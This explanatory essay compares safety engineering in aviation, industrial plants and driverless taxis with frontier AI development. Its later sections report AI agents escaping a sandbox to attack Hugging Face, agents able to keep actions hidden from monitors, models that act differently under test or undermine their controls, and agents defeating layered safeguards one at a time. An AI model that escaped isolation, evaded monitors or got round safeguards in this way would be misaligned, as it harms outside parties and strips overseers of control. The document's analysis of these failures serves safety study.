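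EASA also grades AI by its independence, on a scale separate from the letters A to E. At Level 1, the system helps a person who decides and acts. At Level 2, it can act by itself while a person watches and can overrule it. At Level 3, it acts with little or no human involvement. Early products are at the bottom of this scale. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, lists runway overrun warnings and detection of other aircraft as the likely first uses. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, Kairós Aeroespacial makes an AI system that helps crews compare their options and promises that the pilot still decides.

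Having a person involved does not by itself make such a system safe. EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation authorities that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and that people may trust an AI system too much or too little. It suggested that AI tools companies use on the ground need approval if people rely on the output without a full, independent check, but may not need it if someone does that check.

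### ED-324/ARP6983, still a draft

American and European regulators usually accept the same technical standards, so a manufacturer doesn't have to show twice that its software complies. Since 2019, a joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has been writing a standard for machine learning, numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE.

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for an FAA meeting, describes a draft standard that covered only networks trained on labelled examples before entering service and not changed afterwards. Developers could not use the standard for functions that the safety analysis put above level C. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee had not agreed on any initial guidance for levels A and B.

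The draft did not fully match EASA's position on air traffic control software, whose levels are numbered from 1, the strictest. The committee's limit for ground software allowed level 2, which EASA had said it would initially refuse, so a supplier could follow the standard exactly and still not get EASA's approval.

The committee has not yet published the standard, ED-324. The first ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then planned to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026, and EUROCAE (2026) also lists it as under development. Documents showing how to apply the standard to particular uses are due in June 2027.

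EASA was concerned that the standard would come too late to support the rules that the EU's AI Act requires. The FAA objected that the draft focused too much on how developers build a network and too little on the finished product. The agency wants applicants to set requirements for measurable properties, such as the network's expected error and how completely the data cover the valid inputs, and to show that the deployed network meets them. The FAA's objection is reasonable because an assurance level reflects only the developers' effort, and a reviewer cannot check a network by reading it like a conventional program.

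EASA's own rules are also unfinished. Its first proposal, a response to the AI Act, sets general requirements for AI that assists people or works alongside them. Bailey (2025) reports in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that the proposal leaves room for "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas". A second proposal will apply the general requirements to each part of aviation.

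| Document | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| EASA's general proposal, NPA 2025-07 | Published on 10 November 2025; comments closed in March 2026; EASA had not yet responded to them by September |
| EASA's proposal for each part of aviation | Planned for 2026 and still to come in September |
| Third issue of EASA's concept paper | Proposed on 3 June 2026; comments closed on 12 August |

Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that the first consultation would last three months, so it ran about a month longer than planned. The third issue of the concept paper covers more difficult topics. According to EASA (2026), these include Level 3 systems, whose human user may be absent, and reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error.

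Until these documents are final, companies have to agree with regulators case by case on what evidence is needed. This is slow and expensive, and two regulators may ask for different things. But the missing standard does not justify putting a neural network in charge of a rudder. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) still describes uncertainty about how to certify machine learning with confidence for uses such as autonomous flight control and collision avoidance.

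### Advice for power plants and factories

Outside aviation, many owners of industrial equipment can install AI without asking a regulator to approve the network. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) advises them on how to do it. CISA, the American agency responsible for infrastructure security, wrote the guidance with eight other agencies, from seven countries in all. "Operational technology" means equipment, such as the valves of a water works, that monitors or controls physical processes.

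The agencies write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because it may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions by itself and can invent plausible but false information. They name language models only as an example, so the warning could also cover other kinds of AI. But they do not object to all machine learning near the machinery. They note that some modern controllers already run small predictive models for jobs such as spotting anomalies, while companies typically use language models in their business systems.

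The agencies also describe a fictional power company that wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. If the AI is wrong, the company may replace a part too early, which wastes money but hurts nobody. In a related example, such a system has read-only access to the plant's data. The agencies recommend that a plant send data out to the AI and give the AI no permanent connection back in. The wiring then limits what the AI can do, even when the AI is wrong or someone has hacked it.

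Even an adviser of this kind can cause trouble by raising false alarms. The agencies tell owners to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose 10 of 1,000 generators will fail within 30 days, and the AI detects 95 per cent of those but also flags 5 per cent of the healthy ones. It will raise about 59 alarms, about 50 of them false. After checking a dozen healthy generators, technicians may respond more slowly to the next alarm.

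Where AI does affect a process, owners should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. The agencies want them to set thresholds for this in advance, such as a minimum performance below which the plant stops using the AI. On the compressed-air tank, an AI controller might control the compressor to reduce its electricity use. If it let the pressure leave the range of 8 to 10 bar, an ordinary pressure switch would take over the compressor. The relief valves and the thick wall would not change.

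Manual control is the weaker of the two fallbacks. The agencies warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails, and that a fault in an active control system can escalate before anyone notices. Aviation has had this problem with conventional automation. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France A330 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at night with unreliable speed readings. They stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. A plant that names its operators as the backup should have them practice running the process by hand regularly, including when production is behind schedule.

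The agencies' guidance expects that, as operators gain experience, they can replace fixed software safety thresholds with anomaly detection, which looks for unusual patterns. This could weaken a plant's protection. An anomaly detector may find subtle faults that a fixed limit would miss, but one that learned what is normal from the plant's data needs much the same evidence as the AI it is supposed to monitor. An owner can safely add the detector while keeping the fixed limit as a backup.

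All of this advice is voluntary, and each owner sets its own thresholds, so a manager with a production target could choose lenient ones. The agencies acknowledge that current international standards for AI mostly concern office and business computing, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards required for critical infrastructure.

### When every taxi stops

Unlike an airliner, a driverless car can stop. Engineers call a stable, stopped state a minimal risk condition. Stopping is a good choice for one car at the side of a quiet road, but on 20 December 2025, many of Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco stopped within a few hours of each other.

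A fire at an electrical substation had cut power to about 130,000 customers, roughly a third of the city, and many traffic lights were dark. Taxis waited at junctions and in traffic lanes with their hazard lights flashing, while other drivers tried to get round them.

Waymo said a few days later that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they had crossed more than 7,000 dark lights on the day of the power cut. But the cars sometimes asked staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed, a check that Waymo said it had introduced out of caution when its service was much smaller. During the power cut, so many requests came in at once that a backlog built up, and the delayed answers added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service that evening, told the cars to pull over, and brought them back to its depots in groups.

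The city's mayor, Daniel Lurie, gave a less flattering account. He said he had called Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to leave the streets immediately, and that the company needed to act sooner on its own. The two accounts agree on what the cars did but differ on whether Waymo recognised the problem quickly enough.

Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose a company has 800 cars and enough staff to answer 20 requests a minute. On a normal day it receives five a minute, and nobody waits long. When the lights fail, 60 requests arrive every minute. After ten minutes, 400 cars, half the fleet, are standing in the road waiting for an answer, although every car has followed its instructions correctly. The last car in the queue will wait 20 minutes.

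The harm to other people depends on how many cars stop together. If each of the 800 cars stopped at random 1 per cent of the time, about eight would be stationary at any moment, spread over the whole city. A power cut can stop hundreds of cars together in the same few districts. It also creates emergencies that fire engines and ambulances have to reach. A smaller stoppage had occurred in August 2023, when as many as ten Cruise taxis stopped together in the city's North Beach district. Cruise blamed an overloaded mobile network.

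Waymo responded with a software update that gives its cars information about power cuts so they can cross dark junctions more decisively. It also promised to improve its emergency procedures and its coordination with the city. The update should shorten the queue, but it removes a human check in unusual conditions, where the cars' driving is least tested. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that the cars can manage, although outsiders can't tell from that figure how many crossings had a person's help.

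Other changes would reduce the harm from a stop without giving the software more authority. A car could pull over, if there is room, before it asks for help. The company could limit how many cars it sends into one district, or withdraw them as soon as its staff can't keep up with requests for help. A California law in force since July 2026 also lets emergency officials direct a company to keep its fleet out of an area. Such an instruction is of little use once the cars are waiting for an answer in a junction. So a company should have to simulate a citywide power cut and show how many of its cars would stop and how long each would block the road.

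## General-purpose AI and release deadlines

A general-purpose AI agent works through software, so it can do whatever its accounts and tools allow, from correcting a spreadsheet to paying an invoice, whereas a driverless taxi can only drive. OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), deals with harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, a risk that would make the most capable models high-consequence systems. Developers compete to release these models first, and the next release is rarely more than a few months away.

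### Stopping an agent halfway

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to move its payroll to a new system over a weekend. On Saturday evening someone notices odd results and stops the agent. By then it has copied 6,000 employee records, deleted 2,000 of the originals and emailed 300 people to say their bank details are wrong. The copies do no harm, and the company can restore the deleted records if it kept a backup. But it can't take back the emails, and some people may already have replied with their account numbers.

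A stopped agent is in a safe state only if its access has been revoked and someone can undo what it has done. If the agent had scheduled a payment run for Sunday night, the bank would still receive the order after the agent was stopped.

Designers can often provide both conditions. The email system can hold each message for an hour, and the old records can stay in place until Monday. A permission that expires is the nearest equivalent, for access, of a relief valve that opens without power. If the agent's access to the payroll lasts ten minutes and a monitor renews it only while everything looks normal, the agent loses access when the monitor fails. This has the same weakness as the valve. Every monitor failure interrupts the work, so a technician will be tempted to issue month-long access on the last weekend before payday.

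OpenAI has built Control Room, a central stop for its research work. Mint's *How OpenAI’s New Control Room Will Monitor AI Safety Risk* describes it as fail-closed, meaning that model output stops if Control Room itself fails. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Control Room can stop further output within 35 seconds of an order. That doesn't include the time someone needs to notice a reason to give the order. In 35 seconds, a thousand agents that each act once every five seconds would complete about 7,000 more actions, and the stop would not reverse any of them.

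### A failure of isolation

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had assumed that its test environment isolated the agents from the outside world. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to its technical report, OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack. Because this was nine days after the attack began, a faster way to stop the agents would have made little difference.

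Isolation is attractive because an agent that cannot reach anything cannot hurt anyone with its mistakes. Evaluators can let it attempt things they would never allow elsewhere, and every other safeguard seems less urgent. A great deal then depends on the isolation holding. Sandia's weapon designers also begin with isolation, but they add a part that fails early in a fire, so that the weapon is inoperable by the time the barrier gives way.

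The number of agents made no difference to safety either. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Agents that run on the same model resemble the two identical units on Ariane 5, because whatever makes one go wrong is likely to affect many others.

OpenAI concluded that it could not rely solely on a sandbox, an isolated environment for running software, to restrain a capable model. According to IT之家, OpenAI rebuilt its research systems with several barriers and no live internet connection for training its most advanced models.

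### Counting the layers

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a statement from 18 November 2026, groups the company's safeguards by stage. During research, OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes. When its own staff use a model, the company tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. After release, it adds protection against misuse by customers.

These layers do not all work at the same time. IT之家 reports that staff who use a new model inside the company can give it access to the wider internet and to the company's messages, code and infrastructure, so in those cases OpenAI relies more on alignment and monitoring. An outsider who counted every safeguard in the statement would overestimate how many could prevent a particular agent from causing a particular harm.

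Some safeguards also form a chain, in which each depends on the one before. For example, a stop button helps only if a monitor has reported the problem. Suppose the monitor misses 1 harmful action in 20, and the stop button fails 1 time in 100 when used. Harmful actions would then go ahead about 6 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95 × 0.99). If either safeguard could prevent the harm alone, and they failed independently, the figure would be 0.05 per cent (0.05 × 0.01).

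The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's internal system earlier in 2026 and reported in October that agents could have kept hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). If a stop depends on the monitor, anything that prevents monitoring also prevents the stop from working.

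Adding a second model as a monitor may help less than it seems, because models tend to accept each other's mistakes. Training methods also have overlapping weaknesses, and Dung and Mai found that the methods easiest to adopt share most of theirs. A payment limit set by the company's bank is a better second layer for the payroll agent. It could still fail, but probably for reasons unrelated to the model's training or the monitor's judgement.

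### A margin without a unit

A compressed-air tank that can hold 40 bar and contains air at 10 bar has a safety factor of 4. For an AI model, the load would be what the model can do, and the strength would be how much its safeguards can withstand. Developers have no unit that measures both, so they can't calculate this ratio. Instead, they leave a buffer between the level of ability that triggers a warning and the level they consider dangerous.

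The early buffers were measured in effective compute, the amount of calculation used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the first version of OpenAI's policy, describes tests for dangerous abilities at least every time effective compute doubled. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested at every fourfold increase under its first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023 and aimed for a sixfold buffer.

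Together, the two Anthropic figures leave a safety margin. Suppose a model trained with 1 unit of compute falls just short of triggering the warning. The next test comes at 4 units. If danger begins at 6, the developer can add up to 50% more compute while it finishes the tests and decides what to do.

Testing a model at every fourfold increase in compute works if abilities grow steadily, but they may not. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* points out that the ability to learn from examples in a prompt, which changed what models could be used for, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute, so another important change might take only a threefold increase. Such a change could begin and end between two tests.

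Training compute then became a worse measure of a model's abilities. By April 2025, OpenAI was explaining that advances in reasoning could unlock new abilities without as much training as before. A developer who relied on training compute alone could have underestimated what a model was able to do.

The 2025 framework describes its thresholds in words.

| Area | High threshold | Critical threshold |
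|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help to create a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the search for useful weaknesses | Finds and develops attacks on many well-defended critical systems without people |
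| AI self-improvement | Helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Produces a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development, so the High column serves as a warning for the Critical column. But one row compares the model with a novice's tools, another counts the systems it can attack, and the third measures time saved. Nobody can say whether the gap between High and Critical is wider in the first row than in the third, or how many months of development either gap represents. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) reports that reaching an "alert threshold" at Google DeepMind leads company councils to review a response plan. This gives managers some time but not a common scale.

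Even a precise capability score would measure only part of the danger. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that capability scores are one input to a risk estimate. The estimate must also account for the people who might misuse the model, their targets and the steps that lead to harm.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes a new unit, perplexity, for use alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower value means better predictions. If a model gives every correct next token a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

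OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the values are hard to compare between laboratories, according to the Greek news report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (InfoCom, 2026). One reason is that companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models both give a word a probability of one in nine. If the first treats the word as a single token, its perplexity on that word is 9. If the second splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of one in three, its perplexity is 3, although it predicted the word no better. Developers could correct for this by measuring per letter and agreeing on a test text.

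Pachocki also accepts that perplexity doesn't measure the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Training compute was a poor measure for much the same reason. A smooth improvement in prediction can also produce a sudden improvement in the tasks an agent can finish. If an agent's success rate on each step of a ten-step task rises from 80 to 95 per cent, its chance of completing the task rises from 11 to 60 per cent.

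For the first threshold, OpenAI suggests requiring developers to show that they can monitor the model, because monitoring has become harder as models have improved. This would at least test the strength of a safeguard. A developer could plant harmless examples of misbehaviour and measure what percentage the monitor finds, but dividing that percentage by a perplexity would not give a safety factor.

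### Promises to stop

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed the points on which developers' policies agreed in August 2025. One was a commitment to halt development if a dangerous ability appeared before the developer could put suitable safeguards in place. OpenAI's version halts development at the Critical threshold until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, which it writes itself. A group of the company's leaders recommends what to do, senior management accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to show how it complies with Californian and European law, and kept this policy as the framework's foundation.

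The same policy's section on "marginal risk" allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the adjustment publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

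This clause is sensible for misuse, where an attacker needs just one source. If criminals can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, refusing to give the same help may protect very few people. The same argument does not apply to agents that escape control, because the escape of a rival's agents does nothing to contain OpenAI's. If each of two poorly contained systems had a 1 per cent chance per year of causing a disaster, the yearly chance of at least one disaster would be about 2 per cent. Where the clause does apply, other developers can lower their standards towards those of the least careful one.

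Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped the pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A developer with a close rival is under the most pressure to hurry, so the new rule removes the promise when it would matter most, although a unilateral pause might hand the lead to a less cautious company. The new rule is also weaker than NASA's, which required a signed waiver to fly *Challenger* with an unreliable backup seal.

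Competition also affects the time available for testing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate some of its newest models, compared with months for earlier ones. OpenAI attributed the shorter times partly to automated tests. Its framework, updated the same month, calls for evaluations that can keep up with more frequent releases, and for occasional deeper studies to check that those evaluations are valid.

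A shorter schedule need not reduce the number of automated tests. A computer can run 30,000 trials overnight, and if none fails, the failure rate on similar tasks is probably below 1 in 10,000. But automated trials test for problems that someone has already thought of. People looking for new kinds of failure need time to follow up strange results, and a team that is running late is likely to cut this work first because nobody can say in advance what it would have found.

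### Eleven days in September

Developers have also accepted delays for safety. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. On 20 September, a configuration error gave another model in training limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

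During the stop, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times. The eleven-day stop was short compared with the 20 months after the Apollo fire, but engineers can change software much faster than they can rebuild a spacecraft cabin. A stronger objection is that OpenAI, which was paying for the delay, also decided when to end it. Three weeks after training resumed, METR and Redwood had not yet verified the company's fixes for the weaknesses they had reported.

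OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that safety can take priority over a release date. Reuters reported on 28 September, citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. If the report is accurate, OpenAI acted on a failed test before any customer came to harm. Outsiders cannot tell how badly the model failed, or whether OpenAI would have made the same choice without two escapes in the preceding months.

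On the same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI would apply the idea earlier, during training, which makes sense because both escapes happened before release. IT之家 reports that OpenAI expects the process to slow its releases.

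OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each level of ability brings new complexity. Until the company publishes a framework with a pass mark, it can use the documents to record a decision, but nothing in them can force a particular decision. Touzet and colleagues add that a safety case is an argument for a conclusion and does not replace a systematic study of how harm could arise and how likely it is.

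In November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It promised them access to unreleased models, training data, source code and staff, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. The assessors' published tasks are to investigate and report, so although their findings could embarrass OpenAI, they apparently have no power to stop a training run.

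California sued OpenAI in the same month. The state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", and that the company put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. No court has tested those claims yet.

OpenAI's proposal of 30 November addresses the race between developers. The company wrote that its September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage and that it did not know whether other laboratories worked to comparable standards. It wants developers to agree on capability thresholds and to show adequate safeguards before crossing each one, so that a cautious company does not fall behind. The idea builds on an essay Pachocki published on 22 November, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

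Shared thresholds could remove much of the pressure, but only if each company knows that its rivals are waiting too. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's published perplexity figures come from internal code that outsiders cannot check, and that the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. Anthropic has delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, which it says was unrelated to safety incidents. A company can still pause without having pledged to, but competitors and the public then cannot plan around the pause.

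### Old lessons or a new problem?

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that AI developers are ignoring established safety science. In their view, most disasters happen because organisations fail to act on known hazards. They object to treating safety as a model property that benchmarks can measure, because a system can cause an accident even when every part works as specified. They also reject the widespread belief that AI is so new that its safety methods must be developed from scratch.

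Their account of deadlines adds something to the cases of NASA and Boeing. Those organisations worked towards particular dates, whereas Kroll and colleagues describe a permanent rush, in which each release leads straight to the next and nobody gets a quiet month to restore what the last one used up. One of their examples is the submarine USS *Scorpion*, lost in 1968 after the Navy had shortened its overhaul and left out safety-critical work to return it to service sooner. (Leveson's record of no losses in the SUBSAFE programme leaves *Scorpion* out because the Navy had not certified it.)

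Another example is Silicon Valley Bank. Its risk department ran a test that showed the bank was vulnerable to rising interest rates, then changed the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, losses linked to rising rates set off the run that destroyed the bank. An AI developer could do the same by rewriting a threshold after a model reaches it.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue instead, in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, that traditional safety cases depend on a precise specification, known hazards and a system that stays the same after approval. Developers of large AI models discover many abilities only after training, and often have no certified system or known right answer to compare them with. A company that builds on someone else's model may not control when that model changes, so the payroll agent that passed its tests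 on Friday could be running on a different model by Monday.

An AI system, unlike a steel hook, may also respond to the safeguards themselves. OpenAI's framework lists two such possibilities for research: a model may perform differently in tests than in real use, and it may act to undermine the controls on it. For the first, OpenAI proposes either finding a test that overcomes the behaviour or assuming a cautious upper limit on what the model can do.

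Layered safeguards lose most of their combined strength if an agent can adapt by testing each one separately and remembering what worked. Similarly, a combination lock with three dials of 100 positions each has a million combinations, but if each dial clicks at the right number, a thief needs at most 300 tries because he can solve one dial at a time.

Kroll and colleagues could reply that safety engineers have always dealt with systems that adapt, such as operators who hold down reset buttons and managers who reclassify hazards. Jamming the lock after the first wrong number is also an old remedy. For an agent, the equivalent is stopping at the first blocked attempt until someone has explained it. That works only if the developer has decided in advance that such an attempt is serious. Otherwise, blocked attempts will soon look routine, which Vaughan called normalisation of deviance. Kroll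 and colleagues make a similar point about critics inside a company, who change the outcome only if managers have agreed beforehand to treat their concern as decisive. They also call unexpected behaviour in a poorly understood system "just a specific kind of surprise" and not proof of a new kind of danger.

Khlaaf argues that making a model follow its developers' intentions is a requirement, like making a car turn into the correct lane, and that a system that meets its requirements can still hurt someone. Engineers therefore need to study hazards separately, however well aligned the model is. OpenAI now accepts something similar, warning in its November proposal that even perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding.

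The other side's best answer is that AI agents act faster and in greater numbers than human operators. A single operator bypasses a safeguard only occasionally, and engineers can study operators for decades. A thousand agents that each take 10,000 actions a day take 10 million in total. If one action in 100,000 hit a forgotten weakness, they would hit it 100 times a day without looking for it, and the next model might find weaknesses that this one missed. A safety case that engineers revise once a year would be out of date most of the time. Lee and colleagues therefore keep the safety case but want developers to update it continually with new test results and incidents.

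The 2026 incidents support Kroll and colleagues' account of the causes. Unverified isolation and a configuration error are ordinary engineering lapses, and a safety engineer from a chemical plant would have asked about both. But Kroll and colleagues go too far when they dismiss questions about risk "from AI" as a distraction from real systems. A wrong setting in a plant may cause no harm for years until circumstances trigger it, whereas here the agents exploited the lapses themselves. In July they attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack.

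The old methods therefore need the most revision where they assume that a hidden fault will stay unused or that safeguards will fail only by chance. They need much less where they limit what an agent can reach, for example through access permissions that expire or payments that require approval. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they studied, from nuclear power to finance, combine firm guarantees against the worst events with probability estimates for the rest. Nobody can yet give such a guarantee about a large model's behavior, but developers can sometimes give one about what the surrounding system allows the model to do.

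OpenAI's records could show how much of the problem is new. The company has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times. For each incident, an independent team could determine whether a routine check would have prevented the agent's access and whether the agent tried another way after a safeguard blocked it. If routine checks would have prevented nearly all the incidents, Kroll and colleagues are right about where developers should spend their time. But developers will need more than routine checks if agents often found a way around the safeguards.
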